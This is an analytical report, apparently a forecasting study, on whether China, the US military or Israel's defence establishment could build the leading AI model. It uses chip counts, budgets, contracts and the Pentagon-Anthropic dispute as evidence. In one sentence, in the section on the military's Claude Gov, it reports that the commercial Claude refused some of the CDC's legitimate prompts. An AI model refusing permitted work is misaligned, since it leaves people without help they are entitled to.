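| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

Together these chips equal about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. Huawei may not make all 240,000 of the chips that use Chinese HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Without any of those 240,000 chips, Huawei's total would equal about 760,000 H100s. Other Chinese chipmakers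 compete for the same memory, including Cambricon, which aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026.

Huawei's output of AI chips may hardly grow for two years. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, less than Nvidia is making in 2026.

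### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

China has much more compute than Huawei's figures suggest because its developers also use foreign chips. ChinaTalk added up every source it could find, up to about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
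| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Epoch AI's figure of about 1 million for China is lower because it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips made by smaller Chinese companies. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author admits to a lot of guesswork, so the exact match is partly luck.

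A Chinese government speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China.

China could add computing power fastest by buying chips legally. Washington has relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as an H100 in training. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing limited imports, and Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying that the company's business in China had "dropped to zero". A change of policy in Washington and Beijing could therefore give Chinese developers more computing power than several years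 of progress at SMIC.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports, which allege that smugglers diverted chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI then allows for false allegations and assumes that investigators detect only about a quarter of the trade. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each one sells. The two medians are equivalent to 530,000 and 700,000 H100s, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

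Customs records provide some independent evidence that chips are being smuggled into China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

Rented chips are China's largest source of computing power and now its most vulnerable. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres. The delay in sending data over long distances is a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that developers can use such chips for large training runs. It affects messages between China and the data centre, but most of the traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building.

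In mid-November 2026 the United States moved to close this route with a new rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies now have to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If Chinese developers lost all their rented chips, their compute would fall by more than a third.

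Moonshot expects that losing its overseas compute would increase the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has also announced a delay to its next model.

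### Pooling every chip in one project

If Beijing took control of every AI chip in China to train one model, it would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, based on ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025. This excludes chips rented abroad, in countries such as Malaysia, because Beijing cannot seize data centres there.

At the end of 2025, all of China's chips together had about as much computing power as those of one American company, OpenAI. China had the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s, and OpenAI had 1.74 million. Running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, China's chips could perform 5.6 × 10²⁷ operations and OpenAI's could perform 5.4 × 10²⁷.

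In practice, neither China nor OpenAI could use every chip for training. OpenAI needed half of its compute for customers, and it is reasonable to assume that China would also leave half its chips in ordinary use. A mixture of Huawei chips, older Nvidia chips and smuggled ones would run less efficiently, perhaps at 30% of top speed. China's training run would then shrink to 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations, compared with 2.7 × 10²⁷ for OpenAI.

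By the end of 2026 the comparison looks much worse for China. Huawei produces about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so Chinese chipmakers may have added 1.1 million H100-equivalents during the year. If smuggling continued at the rate ChinaTalk estimates for 2025, it added another 0.3 million, bringing China's total to 3.2 million. Forecasts of OpenAI's power capacity imply that OpenAI has about 7 million.

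| Largest 90-day run, in FLOP | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All chips in China, 40% in use | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| All of OpenAI's chips, 40% in use | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Half the chips in China, 30% in use | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Half of OpenAI's chips, 40% in use | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

On the more realistic assumptions, a Chinese national project would have had about four-fifths of OpenAI's training capacity at the end of 2025 but only about a third a year later. The 2025 estimate is uncertain because China may have had between 1.1 million and 3 million H100-equivalents, and at the upper end the project would have had more capacity than OpenAI. The 2026 estimate is more robust, because adding 1.2 million H100-equivalents to China's total still leaves the project with less than half of OpenAI's capacity.

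Pooling would still be a big improvement on the present arrangement. If the best-supplied Chinese developer has 200,000 H100-equivalents, as assumed earlier, the national project could have done a training run at the end of 2025 more than three times as large as that developer could alone.

Combining the chips would be difficult because they are scattered across the country. Half of China's 2025 total equals eleven data centres the size of Huawei's Horinger site. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that a new network linking 40 Chinese cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a vendor, so an assessor should look for a frontier-sized training run on the network before relying on that figure.

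The project would also take many of the chips that Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers use for experiments, so China would give up a dozen independent attempts at a good model for one larger attempt. If the project's leaders chose the wrong method, nobody else in the country would have the compute to try another.

### Does Beijing want general AI?

A government would accept that cost only if it cared a great deal about being first, and Chinese policy mostly pursues other goals. Beijing has set up the "AI Plus" initiative and made "embodied AI", which includes robots and self-driving cars, a target industry in its latest five-year plan, as Brookings reports. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States expects the best models to bring a decisive advantage, while China expects more from using good models widely and selling them abroad.

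Policy documents can conceal a government's real priorities, so its decisions about chips are a better test. A government that expected general AI within two or three years, and wanted to build it first, would import as many H200s as Washington allowed. Beijing restricted those imports to protect its own chipmakers. It may still want general AI eventually and think that a domestic chip industry is the only safe way to get there, but that plan is for the 2030s and makes a Chinese win before then less likely.

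Some Chinese company leaders have different aims from the state. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, as exceptions to China's general lack of interest in AGI. American developers pursued AGI without a government plan, and DeepSeek can do the same if it can get the chips. Beijing's priorities therefore reduce the chance of a national project much more than the chance that a Chinese company builds AGI first.

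A shock could persuade China's leaders that pooling the country's chips is worth the drawbacks, if it made them see American models as a direct threat to national security. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a Chinese cyber-security analyst compared it to a Gatling gun and wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords".

### The case for China

China's greatest advantage is the number of organisations that can train a strong model, because any of them might find a better method. They have already found several. DeepSeek reduced how much earlier text its models must examine for each new word, and Moonshot trained a model to work with 4-bit numbers, which need less memory and computation. But Chinese companies publish many of their methods, so American developers can use them too.

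China can also train models without Nvidia chips. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (weights) on 50,000 Chinese chips. This is progress since DeepSeek's failure with R2, but the scale is still small. If each chip is half as fast as an H100, a 90-day run on that cluster would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold for a frontier model and far below what OpenAI could do.

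Electricity is another advantage because it helps China tolerate inefficient chips, but it is not what limits China now. At Horinger's rate of power use, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, less than the two largest American sites use together. Cheap power would matter more if China had plenty of chips and American companies could not get enough electricity. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that this could happen after 2030, and that China might have its own advanced lithography machines by then. The argument is reasonable, but these changes would help China only if no American company had reached the chosen finish line before then.

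JPMorganChase also points to China's large supply of AI engineers. Anthropic replies that researchers need compute to test their ideas and discover better methods. Both are right, which suggests that Chinese researchers could make much faster progress if they had more chips. This is another reason permitted Nvidia sales matter so much.

Following the leaders takes fewer resources than leading, because a developer that knows a method works can skip many failed experiments. This approach could put China first only if the leaders slowed down or stopped. A pause of nine months or more by every American developer might be enough, if Chinese developers kept improving without new American models to learn from.

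### The case against China

The main reason to doubt China's chances is its shortage of compute, which a lack of money makes harder to fix. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. State subsidies could make up some of the difference, but they would not give these companies access to memory chips that China can't make or import.

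Chinese developers also depend partly on discoveries made elsewhere. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a review of more than 300 Chinese documents that found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 fell behind schedule partly because OpenAI and Anthropic made this harder, according to The Business Times. Brookings doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, because Chinese companies publish detailed technical reports of their own innovations. The new safeguards should help settle the question, since copying can't have been essential if Chinese models keep pace without American outputs.

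The lag has grown, and in late November Ahmed put it at up to nine months. As recently as September, Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quoted the researcher Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile". Another release as strong as K3 could change opinion again.

Two details suggest the lag will not shrink soon. First, the American rule on rented chips took effect only in mid-November, so it cannot explain the weak Chinese models released before then, and most of its effect is still to come. Second, GLM-5.4, Z.ai's substitute for the delayed GLM-5.5, scored below MiniMax-M4 on the Artificial Analysis index, although the company says the 750-billion-parameter model performs as well as models three or four times its size.

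A Chinese company is more likely to stay within a year of the frontier than to take first place in 2027. Large H200 imports, a long American pause and a new training method that Chinese developers kept to themselves would each be a good reason to raise the estimate of China's chance of taking first place.

### Sources with something to gain

Many of the people who write about China's chances want to influence policy. Anthropic and the Council on Foreign Relations article both argue for chip controls. On the other side, in August 2025 Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a claim that Chinese chips had largely overcome the American restrictions, but Huawei sells those chips and so has an interest in the claim. China Daily, which reported the record-low gap in October, is a state newspaper.

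Anthropic says the claim that chip export controls are futile comes mainly from Chinese officials and state media, while executives at Chinese AI companies complain that they cannot get enough chips. The executives know their own businesses, but they would also benefit if Washington and Beijing let them buy more from Nvidia. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders have been lowering expectations of overtaking the United States. Their lowered expectations deserve more weight than the complaints about chips, because companies that need investors usually have reason to sound confident.

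When a source has a stake in the outcome, its numbers need checking, and independent estimates support some of them. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI, which sells no models, estimates slightly less. There is no comparable check on Anthropic's prediction that tighter controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That prediction depends on how well the controls work and how quickly Chinese developers adapt. The models those developers release in 2027 will provide the first evidence on both.

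## How to read the public record on the US military

The US military publishes no system cards and enters no models in the public rankings, so an assessor has to work from budgets, contracts, officials' remarks and, since 2026, court papers. These show that the military buys frontier models on a large scale, but none points to a frontier model of its own.

### What each kind of document can show

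Budget justification books are the best place to start. The military services and defence agencies send them to Congress each year, and the entry for each research programme describes the work and lists past and planned spending. A programme to train a frontier model would need a large entry, since hardware for a 100,000-chip cluster costs about $3.5 billion. But secret work appears only as a lump sum labelled "classified programs", and AI inside a bigger project, such as an aircraft, often has no entry of its own. A total of all the entries that mention AI would therefore include some spending on aircraft and leave out some spending on AI software.

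Each working day, the Pentagon also announces contracts worth $7.5 million or more. A notice names the supplier and describes the work, which helps to tell a builder from a customer, but the stated value is often the maximum. The June 2025 notice of OpenAI's contract gave a value of $200 million, of which the department committed about $2 million at the start.

Contract notices can also omit software that reaches the military through another company. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California records that intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, partly through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon came only in July 2025, so someone searching for contracts in Anthropic's name could have missed the first year of use.

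The government publishes little more about the intelligence agencies' budgets than two totals, one for national programmes and one for military ones. In fiscal year 2024 they were $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion. Readers can't tell from these totals whether an agency has built a model, but they can use them to judge scale. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly half of the combined intelligence total.

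Bills in Congress show what lawmakers think the Pentagon doesn't know. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights and to report a theft of weights within 72 hours. The senators evidently believe that contractors hold the weights that matter and that the Pentagon can't see well enough how contractors protect them. The bill is only weak evidence about the military's in-house work, though, because its sponsors had no reason to mention any.

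Officials' statements are more useful when they are embarrassing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake. He also said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic", according to Vincent. The second remark deserves less weight, because Michael had led the negotiations that ended in Anthropic's removal and so had reason to praise the replacements.

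Job advertisements can show what kind of staff an organisation lacks. Advertisements for people to connect a commercial model to military databases suggest that the organisation is using AI built by someone else. To build its own, it would need engineers who can keep a training run stable across tens of thousands of chips, and it would have to outbid companies for them. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, so a serious programme would probably hire through a contractor or a national laboratory, and an assessor should check their vacancies too. Secret jobs often have vague descriptions, so a lack of revealing advertisements is weak evidence that no such programme exists.

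### The defence budget next to one company's spending

The Pentagon does not publish a clear total for AI spending. The nearest figure in its budget request for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, is $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. About $9.4 billion of that was for aerial drones, and $1.2 billion was for software and for making systems work together.

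| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pentagon's four frontier AI contracts of 2025, combined ceiling | $0.8 billion |
| Pentagon's request for autonomy software and integration, fiscal 2026 | $1.2 billion |
| Pentagon's whole request for autonomy, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| OpenAI's expected compute bill, 2026 | $50 billion |

OpenAI's compute bill is almost four times the Pentagon's whole autonomy request and about 40 times the software part. The comparison is rough, because a request is not actual spending and OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers. But even if only half of OpenAI's bill went on research, that half would still be about 20 times the software request.

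A larger autonomy budget in later years would not by itself indicate work on a frontier model. The Pentagon could double the budget of $13.4 billion by ordering more drones, without training a model. An assessor should look for money for chips, data centres and electricity, and check whether the government or a supplier will own the result.

### What the Pentagon buys

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified data.

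The portal grew quickly and then seems to have levelled off. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million users at the start of July. In late September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, still put the figure at 1.7 million, out of about 3 million personnel. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports Mazol's estimate that about 500,000 of them use generative AI nearly every day. The smaller number is the better measure of use, because the larger one includes people who may have tried the portal only once.

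Some of the models have military versions, which differ from the public ones mainly in permissions and security. One is Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its monitoring software recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block an answer or send the score to Anthropic.

Such changes can matter a great deal to the user. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A version that accepts legitimate requests is more useful to a government office without being any more capable. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil even started with fewer features than the commercial product. The Pentagon said ChatGPT Mil would begin with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with others added over time. A "military-tuned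 frontier model" is therefore a company's model with adjustments, and an assessor should credit its capability to the company.

Commercial models run on classified networks too. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for this with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Mazol said frontier models would also spread to secret and top-secret networks and to *special access programs*, which restrict information to a short list of approved people. This suggests that the military wants the same companies' models for both its office work and its most sensitive work.

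### Leading in use and leading in building

The Pentagon has built AI models before. Mazol recalled that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. They relied on what he called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Officials then moved the department to commercial models, and the number of users grew about twentyfold. The Pentagon would have had less reason to switch if it had a strong general-purpose model of its own.

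To judge whether the US military leads in *use*, an assessor can compare how many people have access, how recent their models are, which networks they are available on and what the software lets people do. What the software lets people do is hard to establish, even for GenAI.mil. A senior official said early in 2026 that staff had created 100,000 agents on it, yet one of the officials who spoke to Vincent in September could not build any. Access may differ between offices, or the two officials may mean different things by "agent". The number of agents also doesn't measure how much work they do.

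None of these measures shows whether the military is building its own advanced AI. Showing that would take evidence of chips, training runs and researchers, and public statements suggest that computing capacity is scarce. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September that the department did not have enough computing capacity and should save money by choosing models of the right size for each job. Stanley was talking about running models for users, so his remark doesn't rule out a separate training cluster. But it would be odd for a department short of chips for everyday work to use hundreds of thousands of them to train a rival to ChatGPT.

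### The dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence about the Pentagon's dependence on outside models comes from its dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic's terms had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms for more than a year, and during that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

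The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law does not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

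Positions hardened in January 2026. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the complaint was based on a misunderstanding.

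Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a *supply chain risk*, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the designation.

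Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department).

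The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the district court in San Francisco struck down the designation under the narrower law, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the broader law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

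By then the removal was almost complete. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. The work on Maven, a system that analyses intelligence using software from the contractor Palantir, had moved months earlier. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries a BBC report, says that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by 5 October, about a month after the deadline.

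On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it, but other agencies may use Claude.

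### What the dispute implies

The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic suggest that it had no equally good model of its own. If it had, it could have let the contract lapse and moved its classified work to that model. Instead it threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. Immediately after announcing the ban, it was still seeking a contract and told Anthropic "we are very close here". It then required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, while contractors had to stop using it. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, it turned to OpenAI, xAI and Google.

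Michael's remark about having been "solely reliant on one model" supports the same conclusion. He presumably meant classified work, since Gemini had been on GenAI.mil since December. He said he worried that a sole supplier might fall behind the frontier and leave soldiers with an inferior model. As head of research and engineering, he is one of the officials most likely to know about any Pentagon programme to train something better.

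This inference could be wrong. A secret model might exist in a programme that the people buying Claude knew nothing about, or its owners might refuse to let 100,000 analysts use it for fear of a leak. The Pentagon might also have fought Anthropic mainly on principle, to show other suppliers that they could not set conditions. The district court's finding that officials wanted to make a public example of the company fits that reading. The dispute is therefore strong evidence that the Pentagon had no model equal to Claude ready for general use, but weaker evidence that no small, closely guarded project had one.

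The court papers also show why holding a copy of a model is not enough. The government conceded that Anthropic had no back door into Claude once it was running on a national security system. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used it or enforce the two restrictions by technical means. But the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon still depended on the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion's reason, which was that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The builder supplies each new version and decides how to train it.

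The frontier usually rises 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a frontier model that received no updates during the 180-day removal period would end it about seven points behind. That is more than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and China's Kimi K3 in July 2026. If Chinese models kept their usual distance from the frontier, a military that seized the best model in the world but could not improve it would fall behind China's best within a year or so.

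On the other hand, the Pentagon replaced a deeply embedded supplier in about seven months. It depends on the leading companies as a group, and it can replace any one of them as long as another has a model of similar quality. When it lost Anthropic, it lost access to one of the two best models on the market in December, but OpenAI's was about as good.

### The Energy Department and the Genesis Mission

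The Energy Department is the part of the US government that could most plausibly become a builder of advanced AI. Its 17 national laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and employ many scientists who can use them. One of them, Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has trained language models in a project called AuroraGPT, though these are meant for researchers in particular fields rather than for general use.

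The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the department's largest AI programme. The order requires the department to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform, train "scientific foundation models", and create agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. A foundation model is a broad model that others adapt to particular tasks. One trained on materials or plasma physics could be extremely valuable but unable to draft a contract or fix software, so it would not be a frontier model in the sense used here.

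The companies are also part of the programme. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Los Alamos had already put OpenAI's o3 on its Venado supercomputer. So the laboratories build scientific models and use commercial general-purpose ones, which makes sense if they see no point in repeating the companies' work.

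The hardware is no longer trivial. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Each Blackwell chip does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so Solstice would equal about 230,000 H100s. With the whole machine working on one model for 90 days at 40% of its top speed, the run would reach:

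3 × 10²⁶ × 2.3 ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is seven times California's threshold for a frontier model. A government laboratory with Solstice could train a respectable general-purpose model, which Venado could not do in any reasonable time. But the laboratory would still not be first, because OpenAI could manage about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 15 times as much, with half the chips it probably has at the end of 2026. In the middle of 2024, OpenAI had about as much compute as Solstice.

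Using all of Solstice for one model would also mean turning away the scientists it is meant to serve. An assessor can watch how the department allocates time on the machine. Reserving most of it for a single general-purpose model for months would be the clearest sign yet that the government is trying to build the most capable AI itself. A second machine several times larger would be another sign.

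### How the record could mislead

The public record is deliberately incomplete, most obviously because part of the budget is classified. A thousandth of annual US defence spending would pay for developing a leading system, and the lump sums in the budget books could easily include that amount. The spending needed to stay at the frontier would be much harder to hide. Matching OpenAI's $50 billion compute bill would take 5% of all defence spending every year, and the money would have to come from programmes that have supporters in Congress. The classified budget could therefore hide the development of a single good model, but probably not the spending needed for a lasting lead.

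The intelligence agencies are better candidates than the armed forces. They employ many mathematicians, keep secrets well and were years ahead of university researchers in parts of cryptography. But cryptography needed clever people more than hardware. A frontier model needs both, and the hardware is hard to hide. Like the Pentagon, the agencies are also known to have used Claude since 2024. In August 2026, while the lawsuits continued, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

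The government also has data that no company can buy, such as satellite images, intercepted messages and the results of nuclear tests. Training on this data could produce the world's best model for reading radar images or tracking submarines, but it would probably do little for programming or mathematics, where developers can generate practice problems and check the answers automatically. The government can also benefit from its data without building a frontier model, by adapting a commercial one on a classified network at a small fraction of the cost.

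Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that officials have at least considered using their legal powers over industry to compel a company to supply its model. Such an order could change who controls the best model, but the company's researchers would still have built it.

People who suspect that the military already has better AI may be partly right, because the government could get a company's newest model before the public does, or a version without the public safeguards. An agency that received Mythos Preview when Anthropic's own staff did would have had a model built by Anthropic that was better than any on sale.

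## How to read the public record on Israel's defence establishment

Israel has far fewer AI chips than China or the leading American companies, and people name it as a candidate mainly because of its military's reputation. The military deserves that reputation for using AI, but the only large language model it is publicly known to have trained is a specialised one for Arabic.

### Why Israel's name comes up

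The Israeli army has used AI in war on a large scale since October 2023. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, describes a program called Lavender, which marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. The army bombed many of them, usually at home, although the program had a known error rate of 10%. In The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-MAFAT official*, Golan Malca, a former official in the Defence Ministry's research directorate, says the army added AI to about 30% of its systems within a year of the Hamas attack of 7 October.

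None of this required a frontier model. Lavender looked for people who shared characteristics with known militants, a sorting task that much smaller models can do. Malca says infantry soldiers received technology adapted from smartphones, commercial drones and civilian algorithms. He now works for a defence contractor, so he has a reason to be enthusiastic. His 30% figure also counts any system that contains AI, however little.

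Israel's intelligence units also have a reputation for talent. Unit 8200 scouts recruits while they are still at school and values the ability to learn quickly, and its veterans staff much of the country's technology industry. A frontier AI developer needs people like that, but most of them leave the army after a few years, and a developer also needs chips.

Secrecy makes it easy to imagine that the army has built more than the public record shows. Ynet noted in September 2026 that most of what the public knows about the army's use of AI to find targets has come from investigations by foreign media. When +972 Magazine and its partners asked about the Arabic model, the army declined to answer specific questions, citing "the sensitive nature of the information". An army would give that answer about a small model as readily as about a large one, so the refusal is very little evidence of what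 it has built.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

The Israeli army began exploring language models soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to +972 Magazine, OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an offline network. Existing models also handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects that Palestinians use on the phone, so military intelligence decided to train its own.

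Progress was slow until the war, when reservists who worked on language models at Google, Meta and Microsoft joined the unit. Employees of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that makes language models, also took part. The unit trained the model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. Three security sources confirmed the project, and the officer who led it had described it in a public lecture in 2024. The unit was still training the model in the second half of that year, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had started using it.

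The investigation gives neither the number of parameters nor the name of any existing model that the unit started from. The amount of text still allows a rough estimate of the compute, using a standard rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Tokens* are the pieces of words that a model reads. If an Arabic word makes two tokens, 100 billion words make 200 billion tokens. Suppose the model had 70 billion parameters, which would be large for a military project, and read all the text once:

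6 × 70 billion × 200 billion ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of California's threshold for a frontier model. A thousand H100s could finish the training run in two or three days, and the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need about 35 minutes. Training a model ten times larger would still fall far below the threshold. The unit may also have started from an open-weight model, in which case that model's developer would have supplied much of the general ability.

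Only the project's data was unusual. Hardly any transcripts of spoken Arabic exist on the internet, so even a dull phone call about meeting outside a school was useful for training. The resulting model could be better than any commercial model at understanding conversations in a Palestinian dialect, but the recordings would add little to its general ability, as with the US government's secret data.

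### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The army eventually bought OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. As with the Pentagon, this suggests that the army had no equally good model of its own, although it might have preferred a commercial product for routine work even if it had one.

Because the Israeli army buys services from cloud companies, those companies can cut it off. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli Defence Ministry. The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, and Microsoft's review found evidence for parts of that report. The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying it, but Israel cannot make that threat against an American company.

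Israeli officials worry openly about depending on foreign AI. Erez Askal, the head of the national AI directorate, said in November 2026 that whoever controls AI "will control the switch of states", according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026). Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reports that his directorate wants a national model partly in case a foreign company or government cuts off Israeli institutions.

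### New units and a small contract

Several military bodies with "AI" in their names appeared in the second half of 2026. In early September the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, signed an order creating a branch of the army for unmanned vehicles, robots and AI. NEWSru.co.il reports that the branch will develop robots for land, air and sea, and that the army planned to inaugurate it during Hanukkah in December. The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION* adds that the army has set up an AI division within its communications and cyber defence directorate. Zamir wants the army to be "a world leader in innovation", by which he means faster decisions, better intelligence and robots that fight alongside soldiers.

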